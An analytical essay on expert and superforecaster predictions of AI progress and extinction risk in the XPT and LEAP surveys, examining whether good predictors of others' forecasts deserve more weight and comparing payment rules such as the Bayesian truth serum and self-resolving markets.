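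The question was whether and when more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists, so each answer is partly a forecast of other people's opinions. This differs from reciprocal scoring because the panelists will reach their verdict later, after seeing what AI can do. But a forecaster who expects AGI in 2035 and thinks her colleagues will be slow to admit it should still give a later date. The two groups may therefore agree more closely about the panel's verdict than about AI.

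Questions like this are easy to misread. LEAP's first survey asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities, then revised its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected. Someone who is certain that 60% of panelists will choose the slow scenario would answer 60%, but would put the probability that most of them will choose it at 100%.

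The panel also allows a comparison of the same people at two dates, which the XPT's before-and-after medians did not. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two averages fell by about half in nine months.

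Neither this report nor the institute's next one gives the terms on which it pays panelists, so an effect of payment is possible. But new evidence explains the pattern better. If both groups had been shading toward each other, the experts should have come down, and they went up. If only the superforecasters had been shading, they should have stopped at the experts' number. On some questions they have gone past it:

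- They expect AI to manage software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% reliability, by 2028. Experts expect this by 2030.
- They give a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Experts give 62%.

In 2022, the superforecasters expected the mathematics medal five years later than the experts did. AI has improved quickly since then, and it kept improving while the 2026 survey was open. When the survey began, the best measured result on the software benchmark was an hour and a half at 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached three hours and six minutes.

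Part of the agreement may also come from who counts as an expert. LEAP's experts include economists and industry leaders, whereas the XPT's were AI specialists. A broader group's forecasts could easily be closer to the superforecasters' even if nobody had changed their mind.

The two groups could agree about timelines and still disagree about risk, and there are few newer figures on risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) puts experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. It defines catastrophe much as the XPT did. The XPT didn't ask forecasters to assume a scenario, and its medians were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. Today's experts' medians therefore span almost the whole gap between the two groups in 2022, depending on how fast they assume AI will improve.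 The institute doesn't give superforecasters' medians for the same question.

The XPT follow-up gives a rough idea of the effect closer timelines alone would have on the extinction estimates. LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, a 75% chance that it comes by 2065, or about 60% overall. If superforecasters think much the same, and both groups still hold their conditional views from 2022, the estimates of extinction by 2100 would be at least 0.6% for superforecasters (60% of 1%) and at least 3.6% for experts (60% of 6%). Both are higher than the groups' survey-sample medians of 0.225% and 2%, but the experts' figure is still six times the superforecasters'. This calculation mixes different people and definitions of AGI, and the institute's 2026 reports contain no extinction medians from either group to check it against.

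## Why did the people who best predicted others give lower risk estimates?

Among both superforecasters and AI experts, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction themselves. Hadshar compares each group's overall medians with those of its top fifth by intersubjective accuracy (16 superforecasters and five AI experts). The median estimate of the risk of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top superforecasters, against 0.38% among all superforecasters. For AI experts, it was 0.24% among the top fifth, against 3% for the whole group.

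| Question | By | Top superforecasters | Top AI experts | Ratio between top fifths | Ratio between full groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2030 | 0.001% | 0.03% | 30 | 35 |
| AI catastrophe | 2050 | 0.46% | 0.5% | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| AI catastrophe | 2100 | 1.82% | 3% | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| AI extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 3 | 200 |
| AI extinction | 2050 | 0.002% | 0.08% | 40 | 37 |
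| AI extinction | 2100 | 0.088% | 0.24% | 2.7 | 7.9 |

Keeping only the top fifth of each group would shrink the ratio between the groups' estimates of extinction by 2100 from 7.9 to 2.7. That would cut the gap by half on a log scale and by 94% in percentage points, even if nobody skewed an answer or changed their mind. But the ratio for extinction by 2050 wouldn't shrink at all. Weighting people by this score lowers the estimates more reliably than it narrows the gap between the groups.

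The experts' figures call for some caution because the median of five people is one person's answer. Under the spreads assumed earlier for each group, five randomly picked AI experts would have a median of 0.24% or lower about 2% of the time, and sixteen randomly picked superforecasters would have a median of 0.088% or lower about 10% of the time. Luck could explain the superforecasters' drop on this question, but it is a poor explanation for the experts' drop.

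Luck looks even less likely as an explanation for the estimates of extinction from all causes by 2100. Clancy reports that superforecasters in the top fifth at predicting others estimated 0.4%, and those in the bottom fifth 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Karger, in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, gives overall estimates of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. So the experts who best predicted others came close to the typical superforecaster, and the superforecasters who predicted others worst were slightly more worried than the typical expert.

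### The case for giving good predictors more weight

A forecaster has to know which arguments a group finds convincing before she can predict what it will say about AI extinction. If she can do this for people she disagrees with, she has presumably listened to them. If she still gives a low estimate, she has considered the case for a high one and rejected it. A forecaster who badly misjudges the other side may never have understood its case.

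Clancy reads the XPT result this way. Faster science could also bring new biological weapons, and his judgment of whether it does more good than harm depends heavily on which group is right. He estimates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 143 times as high as the superforecasters'. With the experts' forecasts, faster science does more harm than good if humanity's long-run future is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of today's global welfare. That threshold rises to 20,000 to 100,000 years with the superforecasters' forecasts.

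Clancy says he lacks the expertise to judge the participants' arguments, so he looks for other signs of which group is more reliable. Intersubjective accuracy is the first of his three reasons for preferring the superforecasters, and he gives them about a 3 in 4 chance of being right. He then assigns a 50% chance that new discoveries still affect when the danger arrives, and a 50% chance that faster science wouldn't also help end it. Combined with the 1 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are wrong, these give about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. Someone who thought the two groups equally likely to be right would get 12.5% from the same calculation.

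There is some general evidence that agreement with a crowd signals skill. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) sort ways to identify good forecasters into five categories, ranked roughly by how strongly they relate to skill. Intersubjective measures, such as agreement with a crowd, come second, behind measures that use actual outcomes and ahead of effort on the forecasting platform, intelligence tests and subject expertise.

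The algebra shows why this can work. Let t be the right answer to a question, f a forecaster's answer and c the crowd's. Then

(f − c)² = (f − t)² + (c − t)² − 2(f − t)(c − t)

The left side is the forecaster's penalty for disagreeing with the crowd. The first term on the right is her real error, and the second is the same for everyone. The last term averages to zero over many questions if the crowd's errors are unrelated to hers. In that case, ranking people by their distance from the crowd gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

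But if the crowd leans in one direction, the last term rewards people who lean the same way. Suppose the right figure for AI extinction is 3% and the crowd says 0.38%. A forecaster who says 0.5% would score far better than one who correctly says 3%. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe an unbiased consensus as the main assumption behind this kind of score. The two sides disagree about whether the superforecasters' estimates of AI extinction risk are biased.

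These measures also compare a person's *own* forecast with the crowd's. The XPT's score used only participants' predictions of other people's forecasts, so someone who believed the risk was 10% could still have earned a perfect score. Atanasov and Himmelstein leave reciprocal scoring out of their new data analysis because the tournament they use didn't collect the extra answers it needs. Their evidence therefore supports the idea that people who agree with a good crowd tend to be good forecasters, but it doesn't show whether people who can describe a crowd's views tend to be right when they disagree with it.

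If the link Hadshar reports between reciprocal scores and short-range accuracy also holds for long-range questions, the narrower gap would come from better information about who to trust, and it would be unfair to call that compression.

### Superforecasters predicting superforecasters

Hadshar notes that superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters, but this may reflect familiarity with colleagues more than insight into AI. Experts had no comparable advantage in predicting experts. Superforecasters did about as well, even though AI experts presumably knew the views of other AI experts. This could mean that superforecasters understood the experts better than the experts understood the superforecasters. But about 50 of the 80 experts specialised in something other than AI, so most of them were also outsiders when they predicted the AI experts' answers. Comparing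 superforecasters only with the AI specialists would be more informative.

Superforecasters' acquaintance with one another could explain why a combined ranking of all participants would favour low estimates, since it would put superforecasters near the top. It doesn't readily explain the pattern among the experts, whose estimates of extinction from all causes ranged from 1.1% in the fifth who predicted others best to 32% in the fifth who predicted them worst. Acquaintance would explain this only if the less worried experts knew superforecasters better than the more worried experts did. That is possible, since people tend to spend time with those who share their outlook. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster, remarked that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could dismiss recent AI progress, which shows how even a superforecaster might lose touch with people who hold other views.

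An analyst could remove most of this advantage by scoring each superforecaster and expert only on how well they predicted the other group. If the top scorers still gave lower risk estimates, the case for weighting would be much stronger.

### Assuming that others agree

Projection, or the false-consensus effect, would explain why strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts of it, as Karger and colleagues found.

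Projection, the tendency to assume that others believe what we do, can link people's risk estimates to their scores for predicting others even if they are all equally skilled. Suppose everyone's guess about the superforecasters lies halfway, on a log scale, between their own forecast and the superforecasters' actual median of 0.38%. Someone who believes 38% will guess 3.8%, and someone who believes 0.0038% will guess 0.038%, so both will be wrong by a factor of ten. The best scores will go to people whose own forecasts happened to be close to the superforecasters' median.

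Some projection is reasonable because, before anyone has shared their answers, a forecaster's own reaction to the evidence is one of the few clues she has about how similar people will react. If she reached her estimate carefully, she might sensibly expect other careful people to reach a similar one. A worried forecaster who did this would have scored poorly because most participants were less worried, but that doesn't mean she was wrong about AI.

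How people write small probabilities could have the same effect. Someone who never writes a probability below 1% will overstate most tiny risks and guess that others also put them at 1% or more. A participant used to writing 0.01% will give lower estimates and expect lower ones from others. Their scores would then differ because of this habit.

Clancy's second reason for preferring the superforecasters is what he calls correlated pessimism. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that, by 2100, a natural disaster such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The third least worried about AI gave 0.01%. Clancy argues that AI shouldn't affect these answers much, so the difference suggests a general bias, probably pessimism among people who choose to study catastrophes.

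If he is right about the bias, his first two reasons overlap. A general pessimist who projects will overestimate every risk and overestimate what others say about every risk, so her pessimism and her poor score have the same source. Counting both against the experts uses one piece of evidence twice. (The tendency could equally run the other way, with optimists underestimating everything and the others looking pessimistic by comparison.)

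Projection also doesn't easily explain the whole result. In the log-scale example, the best scorers' own estimates should be close to the answers they were predicting, which ranged from 0.38% to 3% for AI extinction by 2100. The median was 0.088% among the top superforecasters and 0.24% among the top experts, both below that range. Either good predictors saw something that led them to lower estimates, or the scoring penalized guesses that were too low less than guesses that were too high.

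### How the score measures a miss

A guess can be only slightly below a small probability but far above it, which matters a lot if the score measures errors in percentage points. For example, one participant might expect every group to say 0.01%, and another might expect every group to say 10%.

| True median | Guess | Miss in points | Miss in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.37 | 1.58 |
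| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 10% | 9.62 | 1.42 |
| AI experts, 3% | 0.01% | 2.99 | 2.48 |
| AI experts, 3% | 10% | 7.00 | 0.52 |

Which guesser did better depends on the measure. In percentage points, the low guesser's total miss is 3.36 and the high guesser's is 16.62, about five times as large. In powers of ten, the low guesser's total is 4.06 and the high guesser's is 1.94, about half as large.

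Squaring the errors makes the imbalance worse. Against the superforecasters' median, the high guesser's squared error is nearly 700 times the low guesser's. Someone who writes 0% without thinking misses that median by only 0.38 percentage points and scores better than everyone who guesses above 0.76%.

A points-based score could therefore produce low estimates among the top scorers even if low estimates were unrelated to insight. Suppose projection ruins the scores of all superforecasters whose own estimate is above 3%, and the rest finish in random order. If the superforecasters' answers follow a bell curve on a log scale with a standard deviation of 1.7 powers of ten, as assumed earlier, the median among those left is about 0.085%, close to the top fifth's actual median of 0.088%. The match is partly luck, because both the spread and the 3% cutoff are rough choices. The same calculation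 for the AI experts, with a standard deviation of one power of ten, gives about 0.6%. That accounts for more than half of the drop from 3% to 0.24% on a log scale, but leaves a fair amount unexplained.

It is unclear which measure the XPT used. Hadshar and Clancy both say that it scored people on how accurately they predicted others' forecasts, but neither gives a formula. The organisers' earlier work provides conflicting evidence. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, the original 2021 version of reciprocal scoring used the squared distance from the consensus, which would favour low answers if the organisers applied it directly to probabilities. But in their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues recommended logarithmic scoring for small probabilities.

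Adjusting for the difficulty of each question wouldn't necessarily help. A common adjustment subtracts the average score on a question and divides by the standard deviation. This doesn't change how participants rank on that question, so anyone who gained from the limit on how far a low guess can miss still gains. A few enormous overestimates would also inflate the standard deviation, making everyone who guessed low look almost equally good.

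The simplest check would be to score the same peer forecasts by their error in percentage points and again by their error in powers of ten. If the people who scored best in powers of ten still gave lower risk estimates, the cap on how many percentage points too low a forecast can be couldn't be the reason. Analysts could also score people on questions with answers far from zero, then see whether those scores predict their estimates of extinction risk.

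A separate survey, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), asked 67 experts in AI research, philosophy, forecasting and related fields about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The experts also predicted how others in their own area of expertise would answer two of the questions, on when such systems would arrive and how many members of the public would believe in them.

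Caviola and Saad scored each participant's peer forecasts and tested whether the scores were related to participants' other answers. Of about 50 correlations, four were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce two or three. None remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, so the people who best predicted others held much the same views as everyone else. Weighting participants by their scores would probably have made little difference to the results.

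Unlike the small risk estimates in the XPT, the survey's median probabilities that such systems would exist were 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050, which left room to guess too high or too low. This difference may matter, because if good predictors give lower estimates mainly when the probabilities are tiny, the way small numbers are scored may be the reason. But the survey is weak evidence. A score based on two questions is noisy, and with 67 people a correlation would have to reach about 0.39 to remain significant after the correction, so a moderate link could easily have been missed. The participants also predicted only their own kind of expert, so the results reveal little about how well people understand an opposing group.

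### What the resolved questions add

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 of the 172 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. For comparison, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

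The experts did better, however, on AI progress. The institute looked at the probability each group had assigned to the actual results of three language model tests and of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
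| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four outcomes weren't independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models drove them all. Multiplying their ratios, which would make the outcomes about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', therefore overstates the evidence for the experts. A ratio nearer to that of the average forecasts, about 2.5, better measures how strongly these results favour the experts on AI progress. The results favour the experts' views on extinction less strongly, because much of that disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI arrives.

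The experts' advantage disappeared on climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50. In both cases the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters, as they had with AI. Expecting faster change improved accuracy where technology moved quickly but reduced it where technology moved slowly, which may be why neither group was more accurate overall.

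These results also weaken one of Clancy's arguments. He could see why overly pessimistic people might become experts on catastrophe, but not why overly optimistic people would do well in forecasting tournaments. Short-run tournaments may favor optimists. In the XPT, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who generally expects nothing dramatic will do well on such questions, and the feedback will encourage her to keep expecting it. That habit could mislead her on a question about something unprecedented.

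Clancy's third reason is the track records of experts and superforecasters. This evidence predates these results, and he describes it as scant. He cites Rhys (2023), who asked academics and superforecasters to forecast the effects of development programmes after two to nine years. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters gave better ranges. He also cites a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, in which experts estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and there was apparently one. This is at best mild evidence that the experts were too pessimistic, because if attacks happen independently, an average of 2.75 would still produce one or none about a quarter of the time.

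The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between individual forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is the most relevant result for deciding how to weight their estimates.

In the XPT, people with accurate short-run forecasts did not give lower estimates of extinction risk. This weakens the explanation that skilled forecasters are better at predicting both events and other people, and that their skill also leads them to lower risk estimates. Either predicting others draws on a different ability from predicting events, or something such as projection or the scoring formula connects predicting others well to low estimates.

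The finding doesn't rule out the skill explanation. Each participant answered only some of the short-run questions, so individual accuracy scores depend a lot on luck, which pulls correlations toward zero. Understanding an opponent's argument may also help more with questions about 2100, which depend heavily on argument, than with forecasting the price of hydrogen.

The next step is to test whether the people who best predicted others were also more accurate on the 38 resolved questions. The institute's article doesn't report such a test, although the tournament collected the necessary answers. Analysts would need to test each group separately, so that superforecasters' familiarity with one another didn't drive the result. With 88 superforecasters, a correlation of about 0.21 would be statistically significant. Analysts could repeat the test in 2030, when the next set of questions resolves.

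If people who predict others well also forecast short-run events more accurately, analysts would have a reason to give their forecasts more weight on short-run questions, but would still have to assume that the link holds for extinction. If there were no link, the best predictors' lower estimates would deserve little more weight than anyone else's.

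## Could another payment rule reward effort without rewarding agreement?

Suppose a forecaster has studied AI for months and believes the risk of extinction by 2100 is 20%, while most other participants say about 0.4%. If the organiser asks her for one number and pays her for matching the others' median, she loses money by writing 20%. Economists have designed other payment rules for questions whose answers nobody can check, and some of them let her report her real view without losing money. How well these rules work depends largely on what she knows about the other forecasters and whether she expects them to come to agree with her.

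### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. It gives high scores to answers that more people chose than the group had predicted. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) calls these answers "surprisingly common".

The serum needs a fixed list of answers, so the organiser would have to turn the probability into a choice, such as "below 10%" or "10% or more". Each forecaster reports her choice and the share of people she expects to make each choice. The score for her choice is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares. She earns a second score for the accuracy of her prediction.

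Suppose 20 out of 100 people choose "10% or more", but the group had predicted that only 10 would. Each of the 20 scores ln(20/10), or 0.69. The group had predicted that 90 people would choose the other answer, so each of the 80 who did scores ln(80/90), or −0.12. The minority answer earns more in this example.

The forecaster has to choose before she knows the shares, so she needs a reason to expect her answer to be surprisingly common. Her own view gives her one, because it is a small piece of evidence about the group. Suppose everyone starts out thinking that either 10% or 30% of forecasters hold the high view, with equal probability. By Bayes' rule, someone with the high view expects 25% of forecasters to hold it, while someone with the low view expects 18.75%. A forecaster with the high view therefore expects most people to underestimate how many agree with her. Under the formula, her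 expected score is 0.12 if she answers honestly and −0.07 if she pretends to hold the low view.

This protection depends on everyone starting with the same expectations about the group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* points out that people in publicly available datasets often have very different priors. If the forecaster is convinced from the start that fewer people share her view than the group will predict, she does best by hiding it.

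An appendix to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes two conditions, which Prelec identified, under which the reward for honesty fades. One is that people give the same answer for different reasons, as forecasters worried about AI could easily do. The other is that the shares are already public. If everyone knows that 20% of forecasters take the high view, everyone predicts 20%, and both answers score ln(1), which is zero. That would probably have happened in the later stages of the XPT, where participants read each other's forecasts. A forecaster would then have no financial reason either to be honest or to lie, which is still better than paying her to match the median.

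But she can lose money if the group overestimates how many people agree with her. If the group predicts that 30% will give the high answer and only 20% do, the high answer scores −0.41 and the low one 0.13. This is a realistic risk, since strong proponents of AI risk in the XPT overestimated other people's forecasts.

The serum also loses precision, because it counts forecasts of 20% and 90% as the same answer. Finer categories would help, but they require more forecasters, since the rule compares the predicted share of people giving each answer with the actual share.

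A related design, the Bayesian market, replaces the formula with a bet. *Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) builds on it to combine forecasts of events that never resolve. In the basic version, people buy or sell an asset that pays a dollar times the share of people who buy it, and buying counts as a "yes". With the expectations above and a price of 22 cents, those with the high view buy and the rest sell. But if everyone knows that 20% hold the high view, the asset is worth only 20 cents, so a forecaster with the high view does better to sell and be counted as a "no".

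### Scoring people alongside those who agree with them

Choice-matching also asks each person to pick an answer and predict how others will answer. Under the rule that Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019) propose in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, her payment is

λ × (her own prediction score) + (1 − λ) × (the average prediction score of the others who chose her answer)

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the organiser chooses. The first part rewards her for predicting carefully. The second gives her a reason to pick her true answer, as long as she thinks people who share her view will make predictions close to her own. She doesn't need many people to agree with her. If she chooses "10% or more", the organiser scores her alongside the others who chose it, however few they are.

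The rule pays a forecaster nothing unless the other participants, between them, choose every answer on the list. A lone dissenter therefore earns nothing whatever she answers, because no one else chooses the answer she believes. The rule also limits how fine the categories can be, since participants must outnumber possible answers by at least two.

The reward for honesty can be very small. In the earlier example, the two camps predict that 25% and 18.75% of people will take the high view. Under a squared penalty, where the worst penalty is 2, a forecaster with the high view expects to lose only 0.008 by reporting the low view instead. The organiser multiplies that loss by 1 − λ. If the split is public, both camps make the same prediction and the reward disappears.

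Cvitanić and colleagues acknowledge a worse problem, which is that a forecaster may think the other camp predicts better than her own. In their example, people surveyed about their occupations might claim to be labour economists, because labour economists know how common each occupation is. Forecasters worried about AI may face the same temptation, because the XPT experts who were worst at predicting others gave much higher estimates of extinction risk than those who were best at it. Suppose 20% of people take the high view, the low camp predicts this correctly, and the high camp predicts 40%. The high camp's penalty is 0.08 and the low camp's is zero. A worried forecaster who has noticed that her camp overestimates its share would earn more by claiming the low view.

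The second task could be a question that resolves soon instead of a prediction about other people. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* gives an example that pairs a question about fusion energy in 2100 with one about a fusion milestone in 2030. For AI, the organiser could pay the forecaster partly for how well other people who answered "10% or more" predicted next year's AI progress. This would work only if she believed that her camp predicts the near future differently from the other camp, and more accurately. That is doubtful, given how similar the two sides' short-run forecasts have been.

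### Paying against a later forecast

Self-resolving prediction markets allow exact probabilities. In the design by Srinivasan and colleagues, which they published in its latest form in 2025, people take turns reporting a probability, and each can see all the earlier reports. After every report, the market ends with some small fixed probability. The organiser then uses the last person's report, r, to score the earlier ones. Someone who moved the forecast from p to q receives

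r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The last few people get a flat fee instead, because they are too close to the end for the rule to work on them.

If the market stands at 0.4% and our forecaster moves it to 20%, she earns 0.61 if the last report is 20% and loses 0.20 if it is 0.4%. She breaks even if the last report is about 5.3%. She would have earned nothing by leaving the forecast alone. So the market pays her for disagreeing with earlier forecasters, provided later forecasters end up closer to her view.

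Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is a forecaster's best strategy in this market if the others are honest and enough people with independent information come after her. The last person has seen her report and every later one, so the final forecast can stand in for the truth. If each person has a yes-or-no clue that is right 70% of the time, their formula requires only six people after her. The market also avoids a weakness of reciprocal scoring, which lets everyone collect the prize by agreeing on a number without putting in any effort. In the market, people who repeat the last forecast earn nothing because they haven't improved it.

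The proof assumes that everyone shares a prior, so a forecaster with a minority view can expect her evidence to move later forecasters as much as it moved her. In a dispute between settled camps, she can't expect that, and she may do better by reporting a number she doesn't believe. Her best report is always the average of the possible last reports, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose her own estimate is 20%. If she thinks the last forecaster is equally likely to agree with her or to be a sceptic who will report 0.4% whatever she says, she should report 10.2%. If she is sure the last forecaster will be a sceptic, she should report 0.4%.

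*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) also raises concerns about assuming that participants share a prior, that they don't care about the outcome, and that their forecasts don't affect it. The last two assumptions don't fit AI extinction very well. Many participants want governments to act on the published number, which would presumably change the risk.

Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster quoted earlier, raises a related problem, manipulation. In a simple market that pays everyone at the closing price, someone can push the price wherever they like, and nobody is reliably rewarded for pushing it back. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), McCluskey argues that the newer design is an important improvement, since M manipulators among N traders have only an M/N chance of setting the final number. But he thinks it is less safe to assume that traders are honest when they are certain that no real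 outcome will ever settle the market.

Even a few manipulators could greatly distort reports of small probabilities. Suppose all 100 traders believe the probability is 0.4%, but five would write 50% to draw attention to the risk. The expected last report is then about 2.9%, so the honest traders should write 2.9%. If the five wrote zero instead, the expected last report would fall only to 0.38%.

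McCluskey also considers a market on whether AI will destroy humanity. It would be biased against scenarios in which AI kills everyone before traders learn anything new. He thinks it more likely that weak evidence will keep accumulating, for example about how quickly AI improves. He also thinks getting the incentives right for some scenarios is better than giving up.

*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) suggests settling a play-money market by a random draw in which the probability of "yes" equals the final price. This makes the market look more like an ordinary bet, but on average a trader still earns the most by predicting the final price.

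### Leaving the 20% unpaid

A much simpler rule is to pay forecasters only for predicting their peers' answers and attach no money to their own estimates, as the XPT did. A forecaster who believes the risk is 20% can then say so without losing money, regardless of any assumptions about priors or later participants, though she still has to care enough to report what she believes.

Once a forecaster knows the other group's median, this design gives her no financial reason to study AI. Organisers can pay for some effort in other ways. For example, the 2023 project between sceptics and concerned participants paid them by the hour, regardless of their answers.

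Organisers could also pay for accuracy on related questions that resolve soon, such as how AI systems will score on next year's tests. The forecaster has to study AI to do well on those, and again no payment depends on her 20%, so she has no financial reason to change it. But these questions lack a firm link to extinction, since short-run accuracy in the XPT was almost unrelated to estimates of long-run risk.

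Paying for a random sample of forecasts can't extend such a scheme to extinction. If an organiser checks only one forecast in ten, chosen at random, forecasters still do best by being honest on all ten. But they know that the organiser will never pay them for having correctly predicted extinction.

Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock proposed *full accuracy scoring* in 2023. It scores forecasts against outcomes where those exist and against other people's forecasts where they don't. In two past tournaments, this identified skilled forecasters better than track records alone, mostly early on, when few questions had resolved. If it were used to pay for extinction forecasts, though, it would again reward agreement on the question where people most need to disagree.

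The table compares the designs by what happens to our forecaster if she reports her honest view.

| Payment rule | If she doesn't know how others will answer | If everyone knows the split |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring with one answer | Honesty costs her money if forecasters share a starting point | Honesty costs her money |
| Bayesian truth serum | Honesty pays | Honesty makes no difference |
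| Choice-matching | Honesty pays slightly | No difference, or a loss if her camp predicts others badly |
| Self-resolving market | Honesty pays | Honesty costs her money unless later participants will move |
| Payment for peer forecasts only | No difference | No difference |
| Payment for near-term questions only | No difference | No difference |

The more elaborate payment rules do best in the first column, but the second column soon applies to a tournament built around discussion. In that column, the Bayesian truth serum does no better than leaving her forecast unpaid, and it is much harder to explain.

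### What happens when people try them

Niklas Lehmann's 2025 review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, covers more than 25 such rules. Many of them make honesty an equilibrium in theory, but Lehmann concludes that nobody can recommend them yet, because the tests are few and mostly weak. He blames the rules' complexity, since a rule can't influence participants as intended if they can't see how their answers affect their pay.

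Most tests of the Bayesian truth serum avoid this problem by not explaining the formula to participants. Researchers just assure them that honest answers will earn more, which the review calls the "intimidation method". In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people who had to give real money gave away 44% of their earnings, while people answering hypothetically said they would give 77%. The hypothetical figure fell to 47% when people were told that honesty would earn them more. This is evidence about the effect of the assurance, but it doesn't show whether the formula itself encourages honesty.

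Another of their experiments is more informative because it left out the assurance. Participants saw real and made-up names, said which ones they recognised, and got a score after each answer. They claimed to recognise fewer of the made-up names as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from their scores that bluffing didn't help. Forecasters working on extinction could also get scores, but it is harder to see what they would learn about AI from those scores.

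The closest application to long-run forecasting used the serum to score experts' predictions of energy prices, which they chose from seven ranges. For oil prices in Australia, experts who predicted a rise of 11–25% or of at least 51% got high scores, while those who predicted a rise in between got negative ones. The middle forecast can't be worse than both of its neighbours, and Lehmann takes this result as a sign that the serum's assumptions failed.

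Choice-matching's second task caused problems in a field test in Warsaw, where researchers asked residents how much they would pay for new solar panels and linked the answers to donations for planting trees. (A later version of the study is *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences* (2026).) The rule requires people to expect the two to go together, but only 54% did, and 25% expected the opposite. People also reported understanding the survey less well with the rule than without it.

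The results for self-resolving markets look better, but the experiments have limits. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, argue that traders will answer the question as written, because it is the only thing they all have in common to coordinate on. In their laboratory experiment, people traded much as they would in an ordinary market. In a later experiment, people who had to guess the share of black balls in an urn were as accurate in a self-resolving market as in an ordinary one. But a very low share of them passed the comprehension check, so many of them may not have noticed how the two markets differed. The markets in these experiments were also simpler than the one designed by Srinivasan and colleagues, who call testing their design the most important next step.

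None of the applications in Lehmann's review is about extinction. Lehmann considers using a Bayesian market to ask whether the chance of a major AI crisis this century is at least 1%, at least 2% and so on, but dismisses asking a hundred such questions as impractical. The XPT seems to be the only large test of any peer-based payment on extinction questions, and it had no comparison group.

The review also argues that these rules should be compared with simply asking people, which "mostly does just fine". By that standard, a complicated rule has to get a better answer from a forecaster than a flat fee would. There is no good evidence yet that any of these rules does so for the 20% forecaster.

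### An experiment on compression itself

Whether payment compresses disagreement is a question researchers could answer fairly cheaply, because they don't need to know the true risk. They need people who already disagree, and a random choice of who gets paid for what. One version would run as follows:

1. Recruit AI specialists and superforecasters, and ask each person for their own forecasts on several long-run risks before mentioning any payment. Include some AI questions that resolve within a year.
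2. Show everyone both groups' medians, so that anyone who wants to shade knows which way to go.
3. Within each group, assign people at random to three arms. The first gets a flat fee. The second earns more the closer their own forecast comes to the other group's new median. The third earns more the closer a separate peer forecast comes to that median, and their own forecast stays unpaid.
4. Ask everyone for their own forecasts again, and compare how far apart they are in each arm.
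5. After paying everyone, ask for the forecasts once more, anonymously and with no money attached.

The average payment should be the same in all three arms, so that any difference between them comes from the payment rule. Researchers should explain each rule plainly and check that participants understand it, without assuring anyone that honesty pays best. Participants shouldn't discuss the questions with each other, since one persuasive person could sway a whole team.

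The relevant outcome is the spread of people's own forecasts on a log scale, both between the two groups and within each. Shading should shrink the gap between the groups by a larger proportion than the spread within them. If both shrink by the same proportion, people may just be answering more carefully.

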